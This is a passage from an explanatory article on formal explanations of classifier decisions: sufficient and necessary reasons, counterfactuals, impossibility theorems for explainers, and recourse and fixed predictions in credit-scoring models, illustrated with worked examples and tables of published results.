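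However, if two features always go together, coverage can't show which one the classifier uses, because the reasons that mention them cover exactly the same instances. Cooper and Amgoud's strictest explainer returns just one reason from each group with the same coverage, and its definition allows that reason to mention the feature that had no effect.

All this assumes that someone knows the constraints. Yu and colleagues extracted them from data as if-then rules, such as "if someone is a husband, then he is married". The rules fitted all the training data and were on average about 99% accurate on held-out test data. A reason that relies on such a rule can fail for the rare person who is an exception to it. They therefore also identify the rules behind each reason so that a person can check them.

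### The objection that the answer may be too long

A sufficient reason always exists because the set of all features always qualifies as one. Boumazouza and colleagues call this set a trivial explanation. The guarantee may therefore seem worthless, since a bank could answer "everything about you" to every customer without knowing anything about its own model.

Minimality greatly weakens this objection. If any literal is removed from a minimal reason, the reason fits an instance of another class. Shorter reasons also give more information about how the classifier treats other people. With yes-or-no features and no constraints, removing a literal doubles the number of instances covered. A's full description covers only A, {F=1, W=0, GPA=0} covers A and B, and {E=0} covers eight of the sixteen instances.

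But a minimal sufficient reason can be as long as the whole instance. For example, if a classifier outputs whether the number of 1s among its features is odd or even, changing any single feature changes the class. Deletion therefore can't remove any feature, and the only sufficient reason for any decision is the whole instance.

Nobody is likely to screen loan applications by counting odd and even, so how long reasons get in practice is a matter for measurement. Yu and colleagues measured the smallest reasons for test instances from several public datasets, with and without the rules they had extracted. The table gives the average number of features for two kinds of model, decision lists (ordered if-then rules) and small neural networks:

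| Dataset | Features | Decision list, without rules | Decision list, with rules | Neural network, without rules | Neural network, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 65 | 7.46 | 3.65 | 7.51 | 3.00 |
| compas (reoffending) | 16 | 5.65 | 3.74 | 4.40 | 2.79 |
| lending | 35 | 5.30 | 4.30 | 4.36 | 2.49 |
| recidivism | 29 | 9.51 | 5.58 | 7.01 | 4.01 |

A person can read a reason of three to ten features, so the objection is weak for data like these, which resemble the records behind loan and parole decisions. However, these figures are average sizes of the smallest reasons, and an explainer that stops at the first minimal reason it finds may give a longer one.

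Minimal reasons are much larger for images. Boumazouza and colleagues found that they averaged between 114 and 280 of the 784 pixels for two networks that recognise handwritten digits, and between 313 and 338 features for two networks that recognise traffic signs. The order of deletion mattered here too. On one of the digit networks, two search methods both found minimal reasons, but those from one method averaged 160 pixels and those from the other 114. These reasons guarantee the class only when each pixel changes by at most 0.05 for digits or 0.01 for traffic signs. A reason that held for every possible image would have to contain one of these local reasons, so it would be at least as large as the smallest of them.

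How much of an explanation a person can take in depends partly on its units. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that participants were most accurate with explanations of at most eight concepts and recommended never exceeding 32. A concept, unlike a pixel, is something a person can name, such as a wheel or a stripe. Pixel counts and concept counts aren't directly comparable, because a viewer might take in 114 highlighted pixels at a glance as a single shape, but a written list of 114 pixel values would be useless to almost anyone.

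One response is to change the model instead of the explanation. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains networks to output a small sufficient set of features along with each prediction. These sets were consistently smaller, more faithful to the network, or both, compared with those from methods that explain a finished network, and predictions were about as accurate. But because sufficiency is only a training goal, a set may not be sufficient, whereas deletion with exact tests returns only sufficient sets.

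Imposing a maximum length, say eight literals, would be simpler but would remove the guarantee that an explanation exists. For the odd-or-even classifier with ten features, every sufficient reason has ten literals, so an explainer limited to eight literals would have to return ∅ for every decision.

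## Necessary reasons and counterfactuals when any change is allowed

An explainer that looks for sufficient reasons can always return the whole instance. The whole instance is not always a necessary reason, however, because a classifier may give the same class to two instances that differ in every feature. An explainer that looks for counterfactuals can change the instance into one of another class, as long as it may change any or all of the features.

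### Necessary reasons for a class

E=1 is core to Admit, but Deny has no core literal, because the college denies both B and applicant C, who have no literal in common. C, B's exact opposite, failed the exam but has applied before, has work experience and has good grades.

For such a class, an explainer of necessary reasons can return {∅}, which violates non-triviality, or ∅, which violates success. Amgoud and Ben-Naim define one explainer that returns every necessary set and so violates non-triviality, and another that returns only the smallest non-empty ones and so violates success. A third returns only the largest necessary set, which consists of all the core literals, and for Deny it too returns {∅}. It also satisfies representativity, but only because every instance contains the empty set.

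No explainer can avoid this choice. Amgoud and Ben-Naim define a coreness axiom, which allows only core literals in a reason, and prove that success, non-triviality and coreness cannot all hold. Suppose an explainer satisfies all three and someone asks why the college denies people. Success requires the explainer to return some reason R, and coreness requires every literal in R to be core to Deny. Deny has no core literals, so R = ∅, which non-triviality forbids.

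The proof requires only one class without core literals, and such classes are very common. If a literal f=v is core to a class, every instance in the class has f=v. Instances with f=v make up half of all instances if f has two values and less than half if it has more. Deny covers 9 of the 16 instances, so it is too large to have a core literal. In a two-class classifier, both classes can have core literals only if each covers exactly half of the instances, and then a single two-valued feature determines the class. Every other two-class classifier has at least one class with no non-empty necessary reason.

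### Five types of explanation for a single decision

Amgoud and Cooper move from classes to individual decisions and ask why an instance did not get a different class. They call an answer of the form "if it were not the case that R, the decision would have been different" a necessary reason, and one of the form "if it were the case that R, the decision would have been different" a sufficient reason. The table below lists sufficient reasons as counterfactuals, with the paper's own names in brackets. In each row, x is the instance and R is the explanation.

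| Type | Definition | In plain words | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | R is not empty, and every instance that lacks any literal of R has a different class from x | Nobody gets this class without R | No |
| Local necessary reason (sceptical necessary reason) | R is part of x, and every instance that differs from x in exactly the features of R has a different class | If all these values of yours had been different, whatever the new values, and the rest had stayed the same, you would have got a different class | No |
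| Global counterfactual (global sufficient reason) | Every instance that contains R has a different class from x | Nobody with R gets this class | Yes |
| Sceptical counterfactual (sceptical sufficient reason) | The same, and R shares no literal with x | You have none of R, and nobody with R gets this class | No |
| Ordinary counterfactual (credulous sufficient reason) | R shares no literal with x, and putting R into x changes the class | If you had had R and otherwise stayed the same, you would have got a different class | Yes |

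Global necessary reasons are the non-empty sets of core literals, so no denied applicant has one. Amgoud and Cooper count the third explainer from the 2022 paper among those that return only global necessary reasons. This is true for Admit but not for Deny, where the explainer returns the empty set.

The two types of necessary reason differ in what it means for R not to be the case. For a global one, at least one literal of R must be false. For a local one, every literal of R must be false while everything else stays the same. The set {E=0, GPA=0} is a local necessary reason for A's denial, because A would get in with both a pass and good grades. It is not a global one, because the college would still deny A if A passed the exam but had poor grades. An applicant who misreads a local necessary reason as a global one could wrongly expect a single improvement to be enough.

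### When a local necessary reason is missing

Amgoud and Cooper show that local necessary reasons can be missing with a classifier that decides where to take a friend. It uses the temperature t and the friend's favourite activity a:

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hot** | beach | beach | beach |
| **Mild** | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| **Freezing** | cinema | cinema | mountain |

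The instance they call x₃ is a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, for which the classifier chooses the cinema. A necessary reason must be a non-empty part of x₃, which leaves three candidates:

- {t=freezing} fails, because a mild day would also lead to the cinema.
- {a=reading} fails, because a friend who liked climbing would also go to the cinema.
- {t=freezing, a=reading} fails, because a mild day with a friend who likes skiing leads to the cinema too.

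An explainer that returns local necessary reasons must therefore output ∅ for x₃. It must also output ∅ for a mild day with a friend who likes reading. The other seven instances each have at least one local necessary reason, even though neither the cinema nor the mountain has a core literal. For example, {t=freezing} is a local necessary reason on a freezing day with a climber, because a hot day would lead to the beach and a mild day to the mountain.

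This can't happen when every feature has exactly two values. The classifier gives some instance y a different class from x. Each feature on which they differ has only one other value, so y is the only instance that differs from x in exactly those features. The values x has for those features therefore form a local necessary reason. This means every applicant to the college has a local necessary reason. B has seven, one for each non-empty subset of {F=1, W=0, GPA=0}.

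Numerical features make the problem worse. Alice would have got her loan with an income of $35K, but her income of $20K is not a local necessary reason for the refusal if the lender would also refuse her at $10K. More generally, suppose that a higher value of any feature can only help an applicant, and that every feature in R could be lower than it is. Lowering all of them would leave the applicant refused, so R is not a local necessary reason. A refused applicant can therefore have a local necessary reason only if at least one of her features is already at its lowest possible value. If the lender instead recorded income only as below $35K or at least $35K, {income below $35K} would be a local necessary reason for Alice, even though the lender's decisions would be the same.

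A weaker definition would avoid the problem by requiring that some, rather than all, new values for the features in R change the class. A reason of this kind always exists, by the argument for two-valued features. For x₃, {t=freezing} would qualify because a hot day leads to the beach. Amgoud and Cooper say that two earlier groups of researchers used such a definition, and that the resulting reasons are of no use to a person when features have several values, because they don't specify which change works. That seems too harsh, since under Regulation B lenders may give reasons that only name a feature, and a refused applicant can at least check that the lender has the right figure for it.

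Amgoud and Cooper also reject a notion they attribute to Darwiche and Hirth, the set of literals common to all of a decision's sufficient reasons. This set always exists but may be empty. For example, A's two minimal reasons for denial, {E=0} and {F=1, W=0, GPA=0}, share no literals. Even when the set is not empty, changing every literal in it may not change the decision. For the odd-or-even classifier with two features, the set is the whole instance, but changing both features gives the same class.

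### When a sceptical counterfactual is missing

A sceptical counterfactual is a set of feature values, none of which the person has, that together rule out the current class whatever the person's other features are. For A, who failed the exam, {E=1, GPA=1} is a sceptical counterfactual, because everyone who passes the exam and has good grades is admitted.

B has no sceptical counterfactual. Any set that guarantees admission must contain E=1, but B has already passed the exam, so E=1 is not new to him and the definition excludes it. The values that are new to B are E=0, F=0, W=1 and GPA=1. If he took on all of them, he would become C, whom the college also denies. B is one change from admission and A is two, but only A has a sceptical counterfactual, because B has already met one of the requirements.

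Amgoud and Cooper's proofs show that, when features are two-valued, a sceptical counterfactual exists if and only if reversing every feature changes the class. If R is a sceptical counterfactual, the fully reversed instance contains R and so has a different class. Conversely, if the reversed instance has a different class, it is a sceptical counterfactual, since no other instance contains all of its literals. By this test, B and C are the only two of the sixteen applicants without a sceptical counterfactual. When features have more than two values, a sceptical counterfactual exists if some instance that shares no feature value with x has a different class. Every instance of the outing classifier meets this condition. For x₃, for example, {t=hot} is a sceptical counterfactual because nobody goes to the cinema on a hot day.

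A global counterfactual may include values that the person already has, so one always exists. Any complete instance of another class qualifies, because it is the only instance that contains all of its own literals. For B, {E=1, GPA=1} is a much shorter global counterfactual. With only two classes, the global counterfactuals against one class are exactly the sets that guarantee the other, so the deletion procedure for sufficient reasons also finds minimal global counterfactuals.

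In their conclusion, Amgoud and Cooper write that their "sufficient reasons", meaning all three types of counterfactual, are guaranteed to exist. Their comparison of the five types contradicts this for the sceptical type, and B is a counterexample.

### Why an ordinary counterfactual always exists

The proof starts with an instance y that has a different class from x, which exists because the classifier uses at least two classes. Let R = y ∖ x, the literals of y that x does not have. Putting R into x replaces exactly the values on which the two instances differ, so the result is y and the class changes.

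For A, the explainer could choose Greg as y, which gives the counterfactual {E=1, F=0, W=1}. This is correct, but {E=1, W=1} would be enough. The proof guarantees that a counterfactual exists, but not that it is short or useful, and y may differ from x in every feature. It also relies on the explainer being allowed to change any feature, including those such as age that no applicant can change.

An explainer can turn a global counterfactual into an ordinary one by removing the literals that the person already has. For B, {E=1, GPA=1} becomes {GPA=1}. The shorter set gives a weaker guarantee, because better grades would get B in but would not help someone who had failed the exam.

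The same proof works for explainers that know only a sample of instances, if the sample contains more than one class. Lim, Prade and Richard (2025) prove in *Ranking counterfactual explanations* that the set of counterfactuals drawn from a sample is empty exactly when no instance in the sample has a different label from the one being explained. They also prove that enlarging the sample never removes a counterfactual. Sufficient reasons drawn from a sample are less secure, because a new instance can show that they don't guarantee the class. A counterfactual from the sample changes the person's features to those of a recorded case, whose class is already known.

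Lim and colleagues illustrate this with eight invented people modelled on COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for reoffending. One is a white man under 25 with a minor offence, no reoffending on record and a medium score. Four of the other seven have a different score, so he has four counterfactuals, which change between two and four features. Two of these change only two features, and one of those two would make him an African woman. He could not act on that counterfactual, but it might still help him question how the scores treat race and sex.

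### Seven combinations that no explainer can satisfy

Amgoud and Cooper state nine axioms for explainers of individual decisions. Success, non-triviality, containment and coreness are already familiar, with coreness now referring to the class of the instance. The other five are:

- Equivalence: instances with the same class get the same explanations.
- Novelty: an explanation shares no literal with the instance.
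- Weak validity: putting the explanation into the instance changes the class.
- Strong validity: every instance that contains the explanation has a different class.
- Sceptical validity: every instance that differs from the original in exactly the literals of the explanation has a different class.

They prove that seven combinations are impossible, using several small classifiers. The college and outing examples are enough to show all seven:

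| Axioms that cannot all hold | A case that shows it |
|---|---|
| Success, non-triviality, coreness | B and C, who share no literal, so Deny has no core literal |
| Success, containment, sceptical validity | The freezing day with a friend who likes reading |
| Success, novelty, strong validity | B, since every set of values new to B is part of C |
| Success, non-triviality, containment, novelty | Any instance |
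| Success, containment, weak validity | Any instance |
| Success, non-triviality, equivalence, containment | B and C |
| Success, non-triviality, equivalence, novelty | B and C |

The conflict between success, containment and weak validity follows directly from the definitions. Containment makes the explanation part of the instance, so putting it into the instance replaces each value with itself and leaves the class the same. A single set of literals can contain either the present values that counted against B or the new values that would get him in, but not both.

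Success, non-triviality, equivalence and novelty conflict. The college denies both B and C, so by equivalence they get the same explanations. By novelty, these explanations can't contain any literal that B or C has. But B and C are exact opposites, so every possible literal belongs to one of them, and only the empty set is left. An explainer that tells people what to change therefore can't always give everyone in a class the same advice.

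Every impossible combination includes success, since an explainer that returns nothing satisfies the other eight axioms. Amgoud and Cooper also prove that these seven combinations are the only obstacles, apart from simple implications between the axioms, such as that strong validity implies weak validity. For example, an explainer can satisfy success, non-triviality and containment together by taking every instance of another class and returning the old values that would have to change to reach it. These are the weaker necessary reasons that Amgoud and Cooper consider useless to a person when features have several values.

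### Why closest-counterfactual methods inherit success

B has seven ordinary counterfactuals, and an instance with more features can have a huge number, so an explainer normally has to choose. In Amgoud and Cooper's description, the explainer ranks every possible set of literals for each question, with ties allowed, and returns the sets that no other set ranks above. They call a ranking faithful if it puts every ordinary counterfactual for the instance strictly above every other set. For B, a faithful ranking must put his seven counterfactuals above the other 74 of the 81 possible sets, but may order the seven in any way.

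Their theorem is that an explainer satisfies success, novelty and weak validity if and only if its answers are the top of some faithful ranking. The "if" direction uses the proof that at least one ordinary counterfactual exists. Because one exists, the sets at the top of a faithful ranking must all be ordinary counterfactuals. The top can't be empty because there are finitely many sets to rank.

For the other direction, suppose an explainer satisfies the three axioms. Novelty and weak validity ensure that everything it returns is an ordinary counterfactual, and success ensures that it returns at least one. We can rank its answers first, all other ordinary counterfactuals second and everything else third. This ranking is faithful, and its top level contains exactly what the explainer returned. We therefore learn little from the theorem about how good the choice is, because even an explainer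 that chose counterfactuals at random would have a faithful ranking to match its choices.

Most counterfactual explainers look for the closest instance with a different class. Some measure distance by counting the features that change, while others add up the sizes of the changes. Amgoud and Cooper prove that any such measure yields a faithful ranking, so these methods have success. When distance is the number of changed features, B's closest counterfactuals are {F=0}, {W=1} and {GPA=1}, and A's are {E=1, F=0}, {E=1, W=1} and {E=1, GPA=1}.

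Another method minimises the set of changed features instead of their number. It returns a counterfactual if no other counterfactual changes only some of the same features. For x₃, Amgoud and Cooper list {t=hot} as the only result, but by their definition {a=skiing} should also be a result, because it changes a different feature and leads to the mountain.

Lim and colleagues also start with the counterfactuals that require the fewest changes, but they break ties by preferring the one that could also serve as an explanation for more of the other people nearby. For the white man in their example, two cases are equally close. One covers three people and the other covers two, so the explainer returns the one that covers three. In tests on 12 datasets, this left a single best counterfactual more than 80% of the time. The tie-break preserves success because it only chooses among counterfactuals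 that already exist.

Without the finiteness assumption, a closest counterfactual may not exist. Suppose a lender approves every income strictly above $35,000 and treats income as a continuous number. Alice then has infinitely many counterfactuals but no closest one, because for any income that would get her the loan, there is a closer one that is still above $35,000. An explainer that can return only a closest counterfactual must therefore return ∅. If the lender rounds incomes to the nearest cent, the closest counterfactual is $35,000.01.

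### What a distance limit does

An explainer can choose the closest counterfactual and still satisfy success, but it may fail success if it only accepts counterfactuals within a fixed distance. Amgoud and Cooper define a threshold explainer, which returns a counterfactual only if its distance from the instance is below a fixed limit. They connect it with philosopher David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, in which the change should be small. Everything the explainer returns is an ordinary counterfactual, but it returns nothing if no counterfactual is that close.

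If the college's explainer may change only one feature, A, the applicant furthest from a different decision, gets no counterfactual, because a pass alone is not enough and any other single change leaves A without a pass. Each of the other fifteen applicants has a counterfactual with a single change. The admitted applicants would lose their places without the exam pass, and the other denied applicants need either a pass or one of the other three changes.

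For a distance d and a limit τ, the threshold explainer answers every question about a classifier κ exactly when

τ > max over x of ( min over y with κ(y) ≠ κ(x) of d(x, y) ).

The inner minimum is the distance from x to the nearest instance of another class, and the maximum is the largest such distance over all instances x. For the college the value is 2. No limit below the total number of features works for every classifier, because a college could require all of its qualifications, and an applicant with none would have to change every feature.

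Engineers study the same situation under the name of robustness. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) defines a classifier as locally robust at an instance if every instance within a distance ε gets the same class. Otherwise, there is an adversarial example, which is an instance within ε that gets another class. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) shows that if an adversarial example exists, so does a contrastive explanation within ε, and *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) adds the converse. A counterfactual within ε is therefore missing exactly when the classifier is locally robust at that instance, so the many existing tools for checking robustness can also determine whether such a counterfactual exists.

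An engineer testing a network that reads traffic signs is pleased when no small change to the image alters the decision. For a refused applicant, the same result is unwelcome, because it means that no small improvement would have been enough. She would want to know this, but she can't tell if the explainer returns only ∅.

### Whether necessary reasons suit people better

Amgoud and Cooper conclude that necessary reasons, whenever they exist, seem to fit human preferences better than the counterfactual types they study. They start from research in cognitive science finding that people prefer short explanations. They compare the five types by whether they always exist, how much information they convey in a few literals, how long they are, how many there are, and how well they separate instances or classes. They did not test the explanations on users, so the conclusion depends on how well these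 criteria capture what people want and on whether necessary reasons meet them.

In their comparison for a hot day with a climber, there is one global necessary reason for the beach, {t=hot}, and there are eight global counterfactuals against it. Six of the eight are complete instances that each contain one of the other two, {t=mild} and {t=freezing}. An explainer that returned only minimal explanations would give one necessary reason or two counterfactuals, which would make the apparent advantage of necessary reasons much smaller.

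People also learn different things from the two types of explanation. If the climber's friend would rather not go to the beach, she learns from {t=hot} that any other temperature would do. If she wants to go to the mountain, {t=hot} doesn't help her, because a mild day leads to the mountain but a freezing one leads to the cinema. An ordinary counterfactual describes a particular instance, so the explainer can also say which class it gets. This matters if, as Byrne argues, people often want to see how to get a better outcome. The briefer type of explanation may therefore give less guidance, and only an experiment that asked people to use both types could show whether brevity or guidance matters more.

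The advantage in brevity also depends on how many values the features have. With two values per feature, every local necessary reason corresponds to a counterfactual of the same length. {GPA=0} and {GPA=1} give B the same information, and he has seven of each. A necessary reason is shorter only when a feature has several other values, because it then covers all of them at once. But every one of those values must change the decision, and the more values there are, the more likely it is that one does not. Local necessary reasons are therefore guaranteed to exist only when they are no shorter than counterfactuals.

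## Counterfactuals when only feasible changes are allowed

An ordinary counterfactual always exists, but the person may be unable to act on it. An explainer that returns only feasible changes therefore sometimes has nothing to return. Amgoud and Cooper use this point to defend necessary reasons, since counterfactuals can then be missing too.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, were among the first to study recourse formally, defining it as a person's ability to get the outcome she wants from a model by changing features she can act on. They show that even a model that just adds up points can leave some people without recourse.

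### What a person can change

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, describe the limits on what people can change about themselves. Most of these limits concern three kinds of feature:

| Kind of feature | What the person can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing | Number of dependents |
| One-way | Change it in one direction only | Having a PhD; having applied before |
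| Linked | Change it only along with other features | Being married and being single; having a job and working hours |

Links between features can also change a feature that nobody can change directly. An applicant can't choose to be older, but if she builds up two more years of account history, she will also be two years older. If being older counts against her in the model, it could cancel out the benefit of the longer history.

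The reachable set R(x) contains every instance that a person with instance x can reach through feasible changes. It always includes x, because she can choose to change nothing. In an example by Kothari and colleagues, a lender uses two yes-or-no features, whether the applicant has applied before and whether she is at least 60. Both can change from no to yes but not back.

| Applicant now | What she can reach |
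|---|---|
| First application, under 60 | All four combinations |
| First application, 60 or over | Her present instance; repeat application, 60 or over |
| Repeat application, under 60 | Her present instance; repeat application, 60 or over |
| Repeat application, 60 or over | Only her present instance |

The most accurate classifier for the 150 people in this example refuses repeat applicants aged 60 or over and approves everyone else. It refuses 42 people, 15 of whom would have repaid, and none of the 42 can reach an instance it approves.

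A feasible counterfactual exists exactly when

κ(y) ≠ κ(x) for some y ∈ R(x).

If there is no such y, the person has a fixed prediction. Because the classifier uses at least two classes, some instances have a different class from x, but they may all lie outside R(x). An explainer that returns only feasible counterfactuals therefore has success exactly when no instance has a fixed prediction. With more than two classes, a person may be able to reach another class but not the one she wants. The main studies of real models use only two outcomes, so this problem doesn't arise in them.

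### When fixed features settle the outcome

Suppose some features are fixed and the person can change the others to any values. Let x_N be the part of x made up of the fixed features' values. Then x has no feasible counterfactual if and only if x_N is a sufficient reason for x's class.

This holds because the person can reach an instance exactly when it agrees with x on the fixed features, so R(x) is the set of all instances that contain x_N. If there is no feasible counterfactual, all of these instances have the same class as x, which means that x_N is a sufficient reason. Conversely, if x_N is a sufficient reason, every instance in R(x) has the same class as x, so there is no feasible counterfactual.

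x_N may contain more literals than it needs to guarantee the class. Deletion then reduces it to a minimal reason, which still contains only things the person can't change.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, give a small example in which only some refused applicants have a feasible counterfactual. A lender predicts repayment from whether a person is at least 60 and whether she has savings of at least $60,000. In their data, the most accurate model approves people under 60 who have the savings and refuses everyone else. An applicant under 60 without the savings has a feasible counterfactual, which is to save more. An applicant who is 60 or older has none, because her age alone is a sufficient reason for the refusal, however much she saves.

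The same thing happens at the college. Suppose that applicants can change their work experience and grades but cannot retake the entrance exam or change F, which records whether this is a first application. B passed the exam and would get in with either work experience or good grades, so B has a feasible counterfactual. The other eight denied applicants have none, because they failed the exam and the fixed value E=0 is a sufficient reason for denial by itself.

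If instead only the exam can change, seven of the nine denied applicants would get in by passing it. A and B would still be denied, because their fixed values {F=1, W=0, GPA=0} form the other minimal reason for denial.

| What can change | Denied applicants with no feasible counterfactual | Minimal reason among their fixed values |
|---|---|---|
| W and GPA | 8 of 9 | {E=0} |
| E | 2 of 9 (A and B) | {F=1, W=0, GPA=0} |

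The success property also applies to admitted applicants. When only W and GPA can change, Greg can't lose his place, because {E=1, F=0} is a sufficient reason for admission. The same is true of three other admitted applicants, which brings the total number of instances with fixed predictions to 12 of the 16. Researchers who study recourse count only the fixed rejections.

Ustun and colleagues worked out when fixed predictions can arise in linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. Everyone has recourse if people can change every feature freely and the model predicts both classes, while nobody who gets the unwelcome outcome has recourse if no feature can change. Otherwise, recourse depends on how far the changeable features can move.

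A hypothetical lender approves anyone whose income in thousands of dollars, minus 100 for a past default, is at least 50. An applicant who has defaulted therefore needs an income of $150,000. She has recourse in theory if her income has no upper limit, but if the model's checker assumes that incomes stop at $120,000, the past default becomes a sufficient reason for refusal.

### One-way and linked features

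A one-way feature is effectively fixed once it can go no further. A repeat applicant can't become a first-time applicant again, so the feature is fixed for her, though not for someone applying for the first time. With yes-or-no features and no links between them, the result about x_N therefore holds for each person if x_N includes the one-way features that person can no longer change.

This isn't enough for numeric features. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has ever made two or more late payments, and an applicant has made three. The count can never fall, so she has no feasible counterfactual. Yet "three late payments" isn't one of her fixed values, because she could make a fourth. She can't get the loan because every instance she can reach has at least three late payments, which is a range of values rather than a literal.

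Links between features can have the same effect when no feature is fixed. For example, a stricter college might require both work experience and good grades, and an applicant with neither might have time to get only one. She can't get in, even though she can change either feature and so has no fixed values. The empty set isn't an ordinary sufficient reason, because the college admits people who have both.

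The general version therefore requires the guarantee to hold only over the reachable set, R(x). A person has no feasible counterfactual exactly when the values shared by all the instances in R(x) guarantee her class over R(x). If those values also form an ordinary sufficient reason, they fix her prediction whatever other limits there are on her changes, but her prediction can be fixed even if they don't. Gorji and Rubin's reasons for constrained classifiers are similar, except that they must hold for every instance that can occur, while R(x) contains only those that one person can reach.

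A link can also create a counterfactual. B is a first-time applicant, but if the college counts B's rejected application as an earlier one, F=0 the next time B applies, and the college admits B with no other change. A would also get in by passing the exam and applying again. The college would reject A, as it rejected B, only if it still treated the new application as A's first. If people can retake the exam, this one link gives all nine denied applicants a feasible counterfactual.

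### Hitting sets

For a person with several sufficient reasons, it helps to know exactly which features must be free. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, provide the answer. They compare minimal sufficient reasons with minimal changes, also known as contrastive explanations. For A's denial, written as sets of features, these are:

| | Sets |
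|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient reasons | {E} and {F, W, GPA} |
| Minimal changes | {E, F}, {E, W} and {E, GPA} |

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set, and it is minimal if removing any member stops it from being a hitting set. {E} hits all three of A's minimal changes, and it is the first reason. A set without E must contain F, W and GPA to hit all three, so {F, W, GPA} is the second reason. Conversely, each minimal change hits both reasons, because it contains E from the first and one feature from the second.

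Ignatiev and colleagues prove that, in general, the minimal sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal changes, and vice versa. They derive this from a 1980s result on fault diagnosis, but there is also a short direct argument. A set of features S is sufficient if changing only the other features can't alter the class. Every change that alters the class must then include a feature from S, so S hits them all. Conversely, changing the features in a set D can alter the class exactly when the features outside D are not sufficient, which means that D hits every sufficient reason.

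A person therefore has a feasible counterfactual exactly when she can change at least one feature from each of her minimal sufficient reasons. A must be able to change the exam and at least one of the other three features, which is possible in 7 of the 16 ways to divide the four features into fixed and free. B has only one minimal sufficient reason, {F, W, GPA}, so B needs at least one of those three features to be free, which is true in 14 of the 16.

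*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature appears in some minimal sufficient reason if and only if it appears in some minimal change. For B, the exam appears in neither, so whether B can retake it makes no difference.

All this assumes that a free feature can take any value in its domain, as *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) explicitly allows. The assumption fails when a feature can change in only one direction or when features are linked. The proof still works if a reason must guarantee the class for every instance in R(x), the set of instances reachable from x, and a change must lead to an instance in R(x).

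If a person's prediction is fixed, there are no changes to hit. The empty set trivially hits them all, so it is her only minimal reason over R(x). An explainer that looks for feasible counterfactuals returns ∅, which violates success, and one that looks for minimal reasons over R(x) returns {∅}, which violates non-triviality. Both results follow from the classifier giving the same prediction throughout R(x).

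### How often predictions are fixed

Kothari and colleagues measured fixed predictions on three public datasets about consumer credit. They wanted to include only indisputable limits that apply to everyone. In the givemecredit dataset, for example, people could raise their income and use less of their available credit, but their age, number of dependents and history of late payments were fixed.

For each person, the researchers' program repeatedly searched for the smallest feasible change it had not yet found, until none were left. It could split features with no links between them into separate, smaller searches. The program then ran the model on every instance it had found in the reachable set. If the model approved any of them, the person had recourse. If it approved none, the prediction was fixed, unless the program had listed only part of the reachable set, in which case it gave no verdict.

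They tested logistic regression, which is linear, and random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees. Cheon and colleagues later repeated the measurement. The table gives the percentage of refused people whose predictions were fixed. The two studies agree on logistic regression and random forests but not on XGBoost.

| Dataset | People | Features people can change | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost (Kothari and colleagues) | XGBoost (Cheon and colleagues) |
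|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc (home equity credit) | 5,842 | 31 of 43 | 22.2% | 31.3% | 22.3% | 53.1% |
| german (bank loans) | 1,000 | 9 of 36 | 7.4% | 28.6% | 7.1% | 11.8% |
| givemecredit | 120,268 | 13 of 23 | 15.6% | 0.2% | 16.5% | 11.5% |

Since the data and the other rates match, the two groups probably trained their XGBoost models differently. The rate can apparently more than double even when the applicants are the same. Random forests have the lowest rate on givemecredit but by far the highest on german, so no type of model is reliably better.

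Cheon and colleagues also counted how many features people had to change. Of the people the logistic regression model refused on heloc, 41.0% could get approval by changing one feature and 36.8% only by changing two or more together. The remaining 22.2% had fixed predictions.

Kothari and colleagues checked which limits were responsible for that last figure. With only fixed features and basic limits such as whole numbers, 0.1% of those refused had no recourse. Adding one-way features raised this to 14.1%, and adding links raised it to 22.2%. One-way features account for more of the total in this breakdown, although the researchers stress links, which many tools can't handle.

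An explainer's failure to return a counterfactual does not prove that the prediction is fixed. Kothari and colleagues applied DiCE, which generates counterfactuals for many types of model, to their XGBoost model for heloc. It returned nothing for 42.7% of the people refused, although about half of them had a feasible counterfactual. For another 42.1%, it returned a change that broke at least one of the limits. Only the remaining 15.2% got a change they could make. A developer who saw only DiCE's output could not have told whether a given failure was due to the model or the tool.

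Accuracy can guarantee recourse. Kothari and colleagues prove that a person must have recourse if the model wrongly refuses a smaller share of all good borrowers than the share who lie in her reachable set. If she had no recourse, the model would have to refuse every good borrower in that set, but there are more of them than it wrongly refuses in total. In their example with repeat applicants over 60, 15 of the 90 good borrowers lie in the reachable set and the model wrongly refuses 15, so the two shares are equal and the guarantee narrowly fails to apply.

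These measurements cover only people in the data, but success concerns every possible instance. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for linear models that checks a whole region at once, such as everyone of a given age and gender. The method looks for a box, meaning a range of values for each feature, in which nobody has recourse. To prove this, it expresses "someone in this box can get approval" as linear inequalities and finds weights with which they add up to the contradiction 0 ≤ −1.

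Dividing heloc by people's fixed characteristics gave 155 regions. An audit of the training data alone would have found that everyone had recourse in 91.6% of them, but this was true in only 54.2%. In the remaining 37.4%, the audit would have missed possible applicants with fixed predictions. Some of these applicants may never turn up, since the method considers every combination of values that the limits allow. In givemecredit, nobody had recourse in 18.3% of the 715 regions, so the fixed characteristics of those groups were enough to guarantee a refusal.

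### Whether a missing counterfactual is a fault

If an explainer has checked the whole reachable set and found no feasible counterfactual, it is correct to return nothing. If it were forced to return something, it would give the person a change she can't make, as DiCE often did. The fixed prediction may be deliberate. Kothari and colleagues say that a content filter should give fixed predictions, because otherwise people could get harmful posts through by changing superficial details. Ustun and colleagues likewise accept that fixed features can make a model more accurate or harder to manipulate.

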